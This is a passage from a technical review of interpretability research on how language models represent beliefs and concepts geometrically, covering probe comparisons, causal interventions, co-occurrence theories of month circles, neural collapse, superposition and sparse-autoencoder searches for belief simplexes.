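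The small covariance can be due to chance alone. For a component unrelated to the target, the covariance in $n$ samples is typically $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The least-squares weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ shrinks.

Chance of this kind cannot explain the Mess3 result, because the data include every sequence. Emneby and colleagues do not identify the source of the covariance, but they report that a single component, with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, has 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight. This component may contain only rounding error, because layer normalization subtracts the average of each vector's entries and so removes all variance in one direction. Even without that component, the probe's direction would probably not affect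 the output. When the researchers restricted DAS to the seven components with the largest least-squares weights, which have over 99.9 percent of the squared weight, DAS found no direction that affected the output.

Too much regularization can raise the intervention loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. They also shrink, so the steering formula produces larger changes. In the Mess3 network, the loss rose again beyond the best $\lambda$ even though the ridge plane did not turn away from the DAS plane. Overshooting from these larger changes would explain the rise.

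### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues ran the same comparison on Meta's Llama-2-7B language model, using people's birth years. They chose this variable because a direction that affects the model's answer was already known. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had found such directions with partial least squares, a regression method that selects directions by their covariance with the target. Moving Llama 2's vector for Karl Popper along one of these directions changed the model's answer from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968.

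The new experiment used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. The researchers fitted the probes to the 4,096 numbers in the layer 8 residual stream at the last token of the name. They then swapped the component along each probe's direction between pairs of people and compared the model's expected decade with the true birth decade of the person the component came from.

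| Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The loss is 13.7 without intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halve it. Some of the remaining loss may reflect people whose birth years the model hasn't learned, since the test compares the model's answer with the true decade.

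In Llama, overfitting accounts for much of the failure. A regression with 4,096 inputs and 8,000 samples would explain about half the variance of a random target. On an 80/20 split, the least-squares probe had an error of 0.05 on the prompts used for fitting and 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. A held-out test therefore detects the faulty probe in Llama but not in the Mess3 network.

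The best ridge direction has a variance of 3.8 and puts little weight on the first principal component, the direction with the most variance (25,570).

### What this changes about the Mess3 triangle

The 2024 network has a belief plane, and its output depends on it. Moving the vector within the plane found by ridge regression changes the next-token probabilities much as the theory predicts. The least-squares fit recovered the beliefs but did not locate that plane, so its weights are a poor guide to where the network represents the belief or to the angle between that representation and anything else. Shai and colleagues also used ordinary least squares, so their fit may have the same problem. The 89.8-degree figure, however, comes from the new fit, which used shorter sequences and different weights.

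The triangle is visibly distorted in the ridge and DAS planes, which may be because the final softmax requires a bent triangle. With the 2024 parameters, the middle of an edge should be 71 percent as far from the centre as a corner is, compared with 50 percent in a true triangle. The least-squares probe may produce its sharp fractal and very low error by using low-variance directions to straighten a shape that the output uses in its bent form.

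A least-squares probe can still be corrected to give the right directions. Its weight on each component is the component's covariance with the belief divided by the component's variance. Multiplying by the variance recovers the covariance, which shows how the activations move as the belief changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) discusses the equivalent relation for probes that separate two classes, where the correction turns the best detector into the difference between the two class averages.

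They tested a continuous range of directions between these two in three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment. They let each direction disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text only by a fixed amount, so that none could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of averages as the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of averages. The problem therefore extends beyond regression on continuous quantities such as beliefs and birth years.

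PCA is less prone to this fault because it ranks low-variance directions last. This strengthens the one-layer Mess3 results of Piotrowski and colleagues, who found the triangles with PCA. But PCA does not test whether a direction affects the output either, and a high-variance component may be unrelated to the variable in question, as with the first component in Llama.

### When an intervention misleads

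Swaps can produce vectors that never occur naturally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can create a false success. Suppose one coordinate differs between two inputs but has no effect on the output, and another could change the output but is 0 for both inputs. If the base is $(0, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$, swapping along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second coordinate is now 0.5, which changes the output even though the network never used either coordinate to represent the variable.

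DAS selects directions only by their effect, so it could select such a direction. Emneby and colleagues argue that their Llama experiment limits this risk because each swap copies a value that the source really has, but the example above also meets that condition. Better support comes from their ridge probes, which were fitted by decoding alone and still ended up near the DAS directions. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion than the inside of an MLP.

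Causal interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which may be harmless. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular methods, including a version of DAS, produced vectors outside the natural distribution. If these vectors differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore, the conclusion about the output still holds. The difference becomes a problem when it activates parts of the network that are normally inactive.

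If a model's vectors lie along a curve, moving one in a straight line can take it off the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution, and its vectors for different means lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the vector for a mean of 300 halfway along a straight line towards the vector for a mean of 700, the predicted distribution was centred on 500 but was much too wide. Moving the vector along the curve instead kept the width close to the intended value.

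They take this as evidence that globally linear representations are often inadequate. Belief-state geometry suggests another reading, in which the point halfway between certainty that the mean is 300 and certainty that it is 700 is a belief that gives each a probability of one half, rather than certainty that it is 500. With a standard deviation of 100 around each mean, that mixture has two peaks and an overall standard deviation of about 224. The wide prediction alone is therefore not evidence against a linear representation of beliefs. Checking whether the prediction has two peaks would help to decide between the two readings.

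### Markovian Circuit Tracing

A stronger claim than linear belief geometry is that the activations fall into a few discrete states with regular transitions between them. Markovian Circuit Tracing is a set of tests for such claims. The model must predict almost optimally, and the proposed states must show the right transition probabilities on sequences not used to define them. Interventions must show that the states affect the output, and the results must be better than those from shuffled labels and from an untrained network.

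X applied these tests to the four-state HMM transformers from the earlier probe comparison, again using four clusters of activations. The transition errors below are divergences from the true transition probabilities. For the swaps, X replaced the whole vector at one position with one from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one, and measured how much the output changed.

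| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Transition error, trained | Transition error, untrained | Transition error, shuffled | Output change, same cluster | Output change, different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.0087 | 0.236 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.0073 | 0.080 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

When tokens revealed the state clearly, the clusters had nearly the right transitions, but so did clusters from an untrained network, because the tokens supplied the structure. Training reliably improved the transitions only when tokens revealed the state moderately well. When tokens revealed little, the clusters did no better than random labels. Accuracy declined in the same way with a second set of transition probabilities.

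X also set the vector to the average of one cluster and compared the output with the token probabilities for the matching hidden state. In the clearest case, using the right cluster's average reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong cluster's average raised it to 0.938. When tokens revealed little about the hidden state, the right and wrong clusters gave nearly the same error (0.0223 and 0.0228).

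The remaining error of 0.323 is not in itself a failure, because no natural activation of an optimal network should produce the target output. The target is calculated as if the current state were known with certainty, but the state may have changed since the last token. With X's transition probabilities, an ideal observer about to predict is never more than 70 percent sure of the first state or 25 percent sure of the fourth.

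The swaps are a weaker test than they look, because X made them after the second layer, which is the last. The vector there directly determines the output, so swapping it gives the other sequence's prediction. Swaps within a cluster change the prediction less, which shows that the cluster groups similar predictions but gives little evidence of how the network computes them.

### Prediction and updating

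The Mess3 interventions by Emneby and colleagues have the same restriction. They changed the final vector, which later positions cannot access through attention. Their success shows that the belief plane controls the next-token prediction, which is almost inevitable in a process where the next-token probabilities determine the belief. It does not show that the network carries the belief forward and updates it.

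To test that, one would intervene in an earlier layer and check the predictions several tokens later. The Random-Random-XOR process is well suited to this test. After the first bit of a triple, one can swap the belief "the first bit was 0" for "the first bit was 1". The model should still give 0 and 1 equal probability for the second bit, but its prediction for the third bit should reverse. If it did not, the network might still represent the belief but compute the third bit from the original tokens, which remain available through attention.

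## Geometry predicted from the statistics of text

Several theories start from counts of how often two words appear near each other and derive how the words' vectors should be arranged. These counts can be taken from ordinary text, for which nobody can write down an HMM's matrices.

### Why months should lie on a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why language models place the months of the year around a circle. They began with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which are simpler than transformers and give each word the same vector in every context. These models learn only from pairs of words that appear near each other.

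Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear together. For unrelated words, $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$. The theory measures association by

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance would produce. Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

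The main assumption is that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so January goes with February as strongly as June goes with July. The four seasons make a smaller example. With made-up associations of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

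Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. Moving every season one step around the cycle leaves such a matrix unchanged, and its eigenvectors are waves (Fourier modes). Multiplying $M$ by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives 0.8 times the same vector, and so does multiplying it by $(0, 1, 0, -1)$. These two vectors are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. The faster wave $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has eigenvalue 0.2. The constant vector has eigenvalue 2.2, but it gives every season the same coordinate, so centring removes it. The remaining coordinates are:

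| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates put the seasons on a circle in calendar order. The third raises two opposite seasons and lowers the other two, which bends the circle into a saddle.

For $L$ items with association $C(d)$ at distance $d$, the wave with $k$ cycles has the eigenvalue

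$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{L-1} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{L}.$$

Symmetry guarantees that the eigenvectors are waves, but the slowest wave does not always come first. Suppose writers often contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, so that opposites had an association of 0.8 and neighbours 0.4. The circle's eigenvalue would fall to 0.2 and the alternating wave's would rise to 1. The first principal component would then separate summer and winter from spring and autumn.

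The circle therefore also depends on how association changes with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months in Wikipedia text falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Under exponential decay, the slowest wave always has the largest amplitude, and the circle for the second-slowest wave has at least half the radius of the circle for the slowest. A plot of two principal components therefore shows a circle, and a third component adds ripples.

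Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. This curve is also made of waves, but with frequencies that are not whole numbers.

### Checks in word embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues calculated the associations among 25,000 words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted circle except for May, whose vector also reflects the verb "may". The years followed the predicted curve, with small kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily.

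The researchers obtained these word vectors by finding the eigenvectors of $M$, without training a network. If the associations are symmetric, the circle follows by algebra. The Wikipedia check therefore tests whether the associations in the text are symmetric, and the claim about training depends on the earlier result for word2vec.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured this symmetry in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average association at each interval explained 87 percent of the variation among pairs of months. The predicted and actual month vectors had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. Consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle, compared with the ideal of 30.

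The theory also extends to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often chords occur near each other changes little with the key, or when inversion swaps major and minor chords. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

Language models are a harder test because no theorem connects $M$ to their vectors. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months again formed a circle, and the years formed a rippled curve. When the prompt was only the month's name, May was out of place at every layer, but with the full sentence this distortion faded in deeper layers. A theory of fixed word vectors cannot explain this effect of context. It also cannot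 explain a ring of words that exists only in a prompt.

The comparisons with Gemma are mainly visual. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Its simplest version assumes $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

Two other matches relate one property of a model's vectors to another, without predicting either from the training data. Storan and colleagues report a match with a cosine of 0.91 for ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, but they calculated the prediction from similarities between the model's own vectors. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) derives waves for numbers by assuming a symmetry in the vectors.

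Symmetry alone is not enough to produce a circle in a transformer. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) reports that transformers memorized ring-shaped graphs perfectly, yet distances between the nodes' vectors had almost no relation to distances around the ring. The pattern of associations may explain this. If each node on a ring of 12 is associated only with its two neighbours, $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $\cos(30^\circ k)$. The slowest wave then has relative size 0.87, while the wave that alternates from node to node has size 1, so even the co-occurrence theory would not predict that the circle comes first.

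A model that represents a concept on a circle does not necessarily use that circle to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle but computes "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition, unlike the small networks that learn modular addition.

### Removing the associations between months

Karkada and colleagues next set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They kept 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words. The months other than May still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the removed associations.

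The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Months that appear near the same words get similar vectors, even if the months never appear together. In the researchers' model, every seasonal word has a time of year when it is most common, and the association between two words depends on the gap between those times. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave then grows with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months matters less as that number increases.

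To test this explanation, they built a small matrix from the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again without associations between months. The circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order.

The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors varied with the known order of the months, so the selection itself accounts for some of the success. Randomly chosen words gave larger errors. The abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences that contain two months, but the researchers edited the matrix instead. Deleting the sentences would be a harder test because it would also change the months' associations with other words.

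### Distance within a concept

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied how the distance between two vectors relates to a distance within the concept, such as the number of days between two dates. They make two assumptions. The first is that values and vector directions correspond one to one and continuously. A cyclic concept then produces a closed loop and a timeline produces an open curve, though either can be bent or stretched. (A continuous curve or surface of this kind is a representation manifold.)

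The second assumption is that the cosine between the vectors of two nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

A short step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up short steps gives the same factor for the whole path, so distance along the curve should be proportional to distance within the concept, even where the curve bends and straight-line distance is not proportional.

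Modell and colleagues estimated lengths along the curve by connecting each vector to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these estimates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours fitted the colour wheel less well.

In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. When the researchers replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

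The researchers chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale failed. Points in order along a curve will always fit some scale perfectly, so the 0.99 describes GPT-2 well but only weakly supports the theory. A proper test would apply the same formula, without further adjustment, to models with other release dates.

The uneven spacing also conflicts with translation symmetry. If the association between two years depends only on the interval between them, all consecutive years are equally far apart, with a squared distance of $2C(0) - 2C(1)$.

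The two theories also disagree about short distances. Doubling a short interval quadruples the squared distance under the assumption about $g$, but at most doubles it under exponential decay. They differ because an exponential has a sharp corner at zero, which adds many fast waves to the curve. The distances in Modell and colleagues' text embeddings fitted only after they projected the vectors onto a few principal components, which would remove those waves. Each theory might therefore hold for a different number of dimensions.

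Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves a more general result for models that predict tokens through a softmax, as transformers do. If predictions are accurate, two tokens have nearby vectors when they occur in similar contexts and distant vectors when they do not. The theorem measures the difference between contexts by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and allows an error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average prediction error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0001. The theorem does not assume any symmetry, so it does not predict a particular shape.

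### Neural collapse

These theories give related words related vectors. The theory of neural collapse predicts that training on single correct answers eventually removes such relations.

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in image classifiers in 2020. When they continued training until the loss was close to zero, all images of one class ended up with nearly the same final vector. The vectors of the $K$ classes formed a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Every pair of class vectors had a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ and was the same distance apart, so similar classes such as cars and trucks were no closer than dissimilar ones such as cars and dogs.

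This happens because the loss rewards separating the correct label from the others and treats all wrong labels alike. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares the losses for a simplex and a circle. With many classes and vectors of equal length, the circle's loss is higher by $\log I_0(1/\tau)$, where $I_0$ is a Bessel function and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. At $\tau = 1$ the gap is 0.24 nats. Neighbours on a circle are hard to tell apart, but a circle needs only two dimensions, while a simplex needs $K-1$.

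For the 12 months, a simplex would give every pair a cosine of $-1/11$. On a circle, the cosines range from 0.87 for neighbouring months to −1 for opposite ones, but their average is also exactly $-1/11$. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that any centred set of 12 vectors with equal lengths has this average. The average is therefore not evidence of a simplex, although the spread of the cosines does distinguish a simplex from a circle. The paper withdraws earlier claims that relied on the average.

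Whether the theory applies to language models depends on how often a context appears with only one next word in the training data. Short contexts occur many times with different next words, and contexts that share next words tend to get similar vectors. A long context almost never occurs twice, so the data usually contain only one next word for it.

### Semantic structure that appears and then fades

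In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on three artificial languages in which every input has exactly one correct answer. The first language combines two colours with four shapes to make eight labels. Each of its 800 inputs contains a unique number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape. For example, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" is related to "red square".

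The researchers compared the similarities between the models' final vectors with two predictions. The semantic prediction depends on how many attributes two inputs share (none, one or two), while the collapse prediction depends only on whether the inputs have the same label.

The semantic structure was clear after 30 passes through the data, and in some models its correlation with the vectors' similarities came close to 1. The structure then weakened over 10,000 passes, while the match with the collapse prediction kept improving. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the early structure.

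The two predictions overlap because inputs with the same label share both attributes. In this language their correlation is 0.71, so even a completely collapsed model would appear partly semantic. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only pairs with different labels and found the same rise and fall.

The second language uses simple sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb determine the class of the object. In the third, the relevant word depends on a nested sentence structure. Both languages gave a similar pattern, but the narrowest models kept more of the semantic structure in the third. This language has 16 labels, and a simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions, so it fits in the models with 16 dimensions but not in those with 8.

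The effect does not require attention or depth. Zhao and colleagues reproduced it in a model that adds up one vector per input token and rescales the sum to length one. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first training step favours the semantic arrangement. They also proved that the lowest possible loss requires the simplex.

Co-occurrence may explain the first stage. A whole input has only one label, but "dark red" occurs with four labels, the same four as "light red". The model can learn these shared associations early in training, before it learns to separate every label.

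Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and training stops well before the training loss reaches zero, so it may end while semantic structure is still present. Even with longer training, collapse may never occur, because a model cannot rely on memorized continuations for text that is new to it. It can at best predict the range of plausible next words, and contexts with similar ranges benefit from similar vectors. Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work.

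Abrahao grouped the next tokens in real language models into categories and calculated how much of the variance lies between the categories. In the Pythia models, this share peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand training steps and fell to between 5 and 7 percent by mid-training. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. Category structure therefore fades in real models but does not disappear. The peak comes so early that stopping there would produce a poor language model.

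The finished models were far from collapse. In 13 of the 14 models Abrahao examined, 79 to 91 percent of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. Complete collapse would reduce this share to zero.

### Overlaps between more vectors than dimensions

A language model has to represent far more features, such as words and concepts, than its vectors have dimensions. It can do this by storing features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, predict that the average squared overlap (the squared cosine between two feature vectors) falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width.

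The prediction comes from a limit on how far apart vectors can be. For $\nu$ vectors of length one in $m$ dimensions, with $\nu \geq m$,

$$\text{average of } (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \ \geq\ \frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)},$$

and the right-hand side is close to $1/m$ when there are many more vectors than dimensions. The paper states the limit for the largest overlap, but it holds for the average too.

Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on the unembedding vectors of models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap roughly followed $1/m$, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

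Random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/m$. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the random average is 0.00100 and the lowest possible average is 0.00098. Training could therefore improve on random vectors by only about 2 percent, which is too little to detect in noisy data, so the rough match to $1/m$ cannot show that training arranged the vectors to reduce interference. The match does rule out severe crowding, because vectors that shared a common direction or used only some of the dimensions would have an average squared overlap above $1/m$.

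The theory also predicts that the part of the loss due to limited width falls as $1/m$. The fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Wider language models usually also have more layers, so this result does not isolate the effect of overlaps either.

The spread of the overlaps is more informative than their average. In the ideal arrangement all overlaps have the same size, so the square of the average absolute overlap equals the average squared overlap. For random vectors in many dimensions, it is about 0.64 times the average squared overlap. In small networks trained to reconstruct up to 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps between the best-represented features usually varied much less than random ones, except when some features were far more common than others. The smaller variation is evidence that training arranged the vectors. For the language models,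 they used the variance of the overlaps only to calculate the average squared overlap and did not compare it with the variance for random vectors.

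## Looking for belief states in language models

The belief triangle for Mess3 follows from the HMM's matrices, but nobody has such matrices for ordinary text. The words in a forum post may depend on its topic, how formal the writer is and who is speaking, but nobody knows how many such variables there are, what values they take or how often they change. We therefore can't work out in advance what shape a language model's beliefs about them should have.

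Researchers have tried three ways around this. They have searched a language model for simplexes of any kind, trained a new model on text containing a hidden variable of their own design, and given language models prompts from a known random source.

### Sparse autoencoders

The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, has 3,584 dimensions, and a belief about one hidden variable might occupy only two or three of them. To narrow the search, Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, started from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of directions. In its simplest form, it turns an activation $a$, written as a row vector, into

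$$z = \text{ReLU}(aW), \qquad \hat a = zD,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $D$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that direction in $a$. Training brings $\hat a$ close to $a$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Researchers call each entry, together with its direction, a feature.

The SAE for layer 20 of Gemma has 16,384 features, of which about 68 are active at a typical token. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as references to charities or specific dates. A belief about three states takes two numbers to describe, but a feature has only one direction and one non-negative amount, so Levinson looked for groups of features that might jointly represent a belief.

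### A search for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson first grouped features whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768. For each group, he isolated its contribution to the residual stream and fitted a simplex with AANet, a network that describes every point as a weighted average of a few learned corners. Like probabilities, the weights are non-negative and add up to one. He kept 13 groups whose fit stopped improving much beyond three corners (eleven groups) or four (two groups). For comparison, he divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these random groups passed the same screening.

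A good fit to a simplex is weak evidence of a belief, because several features may each cover a different region of the triangle. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. In his main test, he checked whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single feature in the group. For each group, he compared the R² of the two predictions on the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most. He did this separately for points near the corners and points in the interior.

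He also tried steering the model by pushing its residual stream towards a corner, then asked another language model whether the resulting text matched a description of that corner.

| Group | Features | Tokens won by position, near corners | Tokens won by position, interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
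| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Other eight candidates | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.118–0.356 |
| Three null groups | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one kind of point, and no null group passed on either. Levinson's caption for these results lists one null group as passing in the interior. This looks like a mistake, because position won for none of the 50 tokens in any null group in the table, and none is described as passing in the text.

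Five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three null groups did, which is still weak evidence of a difference. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the real groups 29 percent of the time. The reported p-values are far smaller (below $10^{-14}$ for some groups), but they come from comparing tokens within a single group, and those 50 comparisons all use the same sampled passages. The test was also harder for the null groups, because two of them have about 50 features each, so the best single feature came from a longer list.

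Passing the test doesn't rule out tiling either, although Levinson argues that it does. Suppose a model sorts text into three equally common kinds, with one feature for each and no mixtures. Suppose also that some token has log-probability −3, −2 and −1 in the three kinds. The best single feature separates one kind from the other two and explains 75 percent of the variance. The position in the triangle distinguishes all three kinds and explains 100 percent. Position explains more because it contains two numbers instead of one. If position also explains more in the interior of the triangle, that is stronger evidence against tiling, since pure sorting would leave few points there, but comparing position with the best pair of features would be fairer.

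The steering scores add little evidence. Of the eight candidates that Levinson could steer, seven scored below the best null group. He singles out 768_596 as the only group in which prediction and steering agree, but it is the only one for which he had both results. The other four groups that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering because the judging model could not identify enough of their corners from samples of text.

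The corners of 768_596 seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person writing. The second-person corner is doubtful because the judging model recognized only 7 percent of its samples, even though 78 percent of all near-corner points lay there. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and suggests it represents a common default state. Steering worked between the other two corners, with an accuracy of 0.667 in one direction and 0.429 in the other. But without the doubtful corner the triangle is a line, and Levinson had excluded lines from the search because they look the same as an ordinary linear feature.

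He also tested the method on a small transformer for which the true beliefs were known. It was trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks at once. The method found a separate group for each of the five processes, and the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61 (from 0.31 to 0.89). These figures come from the best of many settings, but in Gemma there are no known beliefs to help choose the settings.

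A search like this can at most confirm that some simplex exists and helps to predict tokens. There are no known probabilities to compare its coordinates with, so the search cannot confirm that they are correct. Levinson makes the same point and calls for datasets in which the hidden variable has reliable labels.

### How sparse autoencoders split a shape

Finding no simplexes would not have been strong evidence against belief states either, because SAEs tend to break shapes up. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain that an SAE can represent a curve with a few features that together span the subspace containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B mixed the two. They needed many more features than the curve had dimensions, and many of those features overlapped. For calendar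 years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) comes from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place. It describes a model in which words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, with "door" towards one end and "wire" at the other. The SAE splits this curve among 23 features. Their automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation" and the sides of triangles, and none of them is about rhyme.

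To recover a shape, one has to group the features that make it up. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, using three features each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Each concept's features stood out most clearly when they measured how often features were active together, or estimated which features made each other more or less likely to be active. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not recover the concepts. This result does not transfer exactly to Levinson's method, which also depends on directions but looks for shared subspaces rather than similar directions, and nine features is a small sample. If the result holds more widely, though, Levinson's search could have missed beliefs whose features point in unrelated directions.

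### Using the model's own answers

Another way to get a probe target for natural text is to ask the model. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They then gave it the same text without the question and fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations.

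With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09. The six emotions were also arranged similarly in the ratings and the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, as that arrangement would suggest.

These results show that the model keeps information about a story's mood before anyone asks about it, but not that this information is a belief in the sense of a probability distribution. A sadness rating of 5 may mean that the story is certainly and moderately sad, rather than that it has an even chance of being sad. There is also no correct posterior to compare the ratings with, so the experiment cannot show whether the model updates too much or too little after a sentence. Bigelow and colleagues included arbitrary concepts as a contrast, and the probes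 predicted those ratings almost as well, with an error of 0.11, so accurate probes are not a sign that the concepts form a meaningful space.

### Planting a hidden variable in text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, obtained a correct posterior by adding a hidden variable to the text himself. A "teacher" model, Gemma-2-2B, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens. As it generated each token, Jerpelea added one of eight SAE directions to its residual stream. He chose directions that were nearly perpendicular and did not tend to be active together in normal text.

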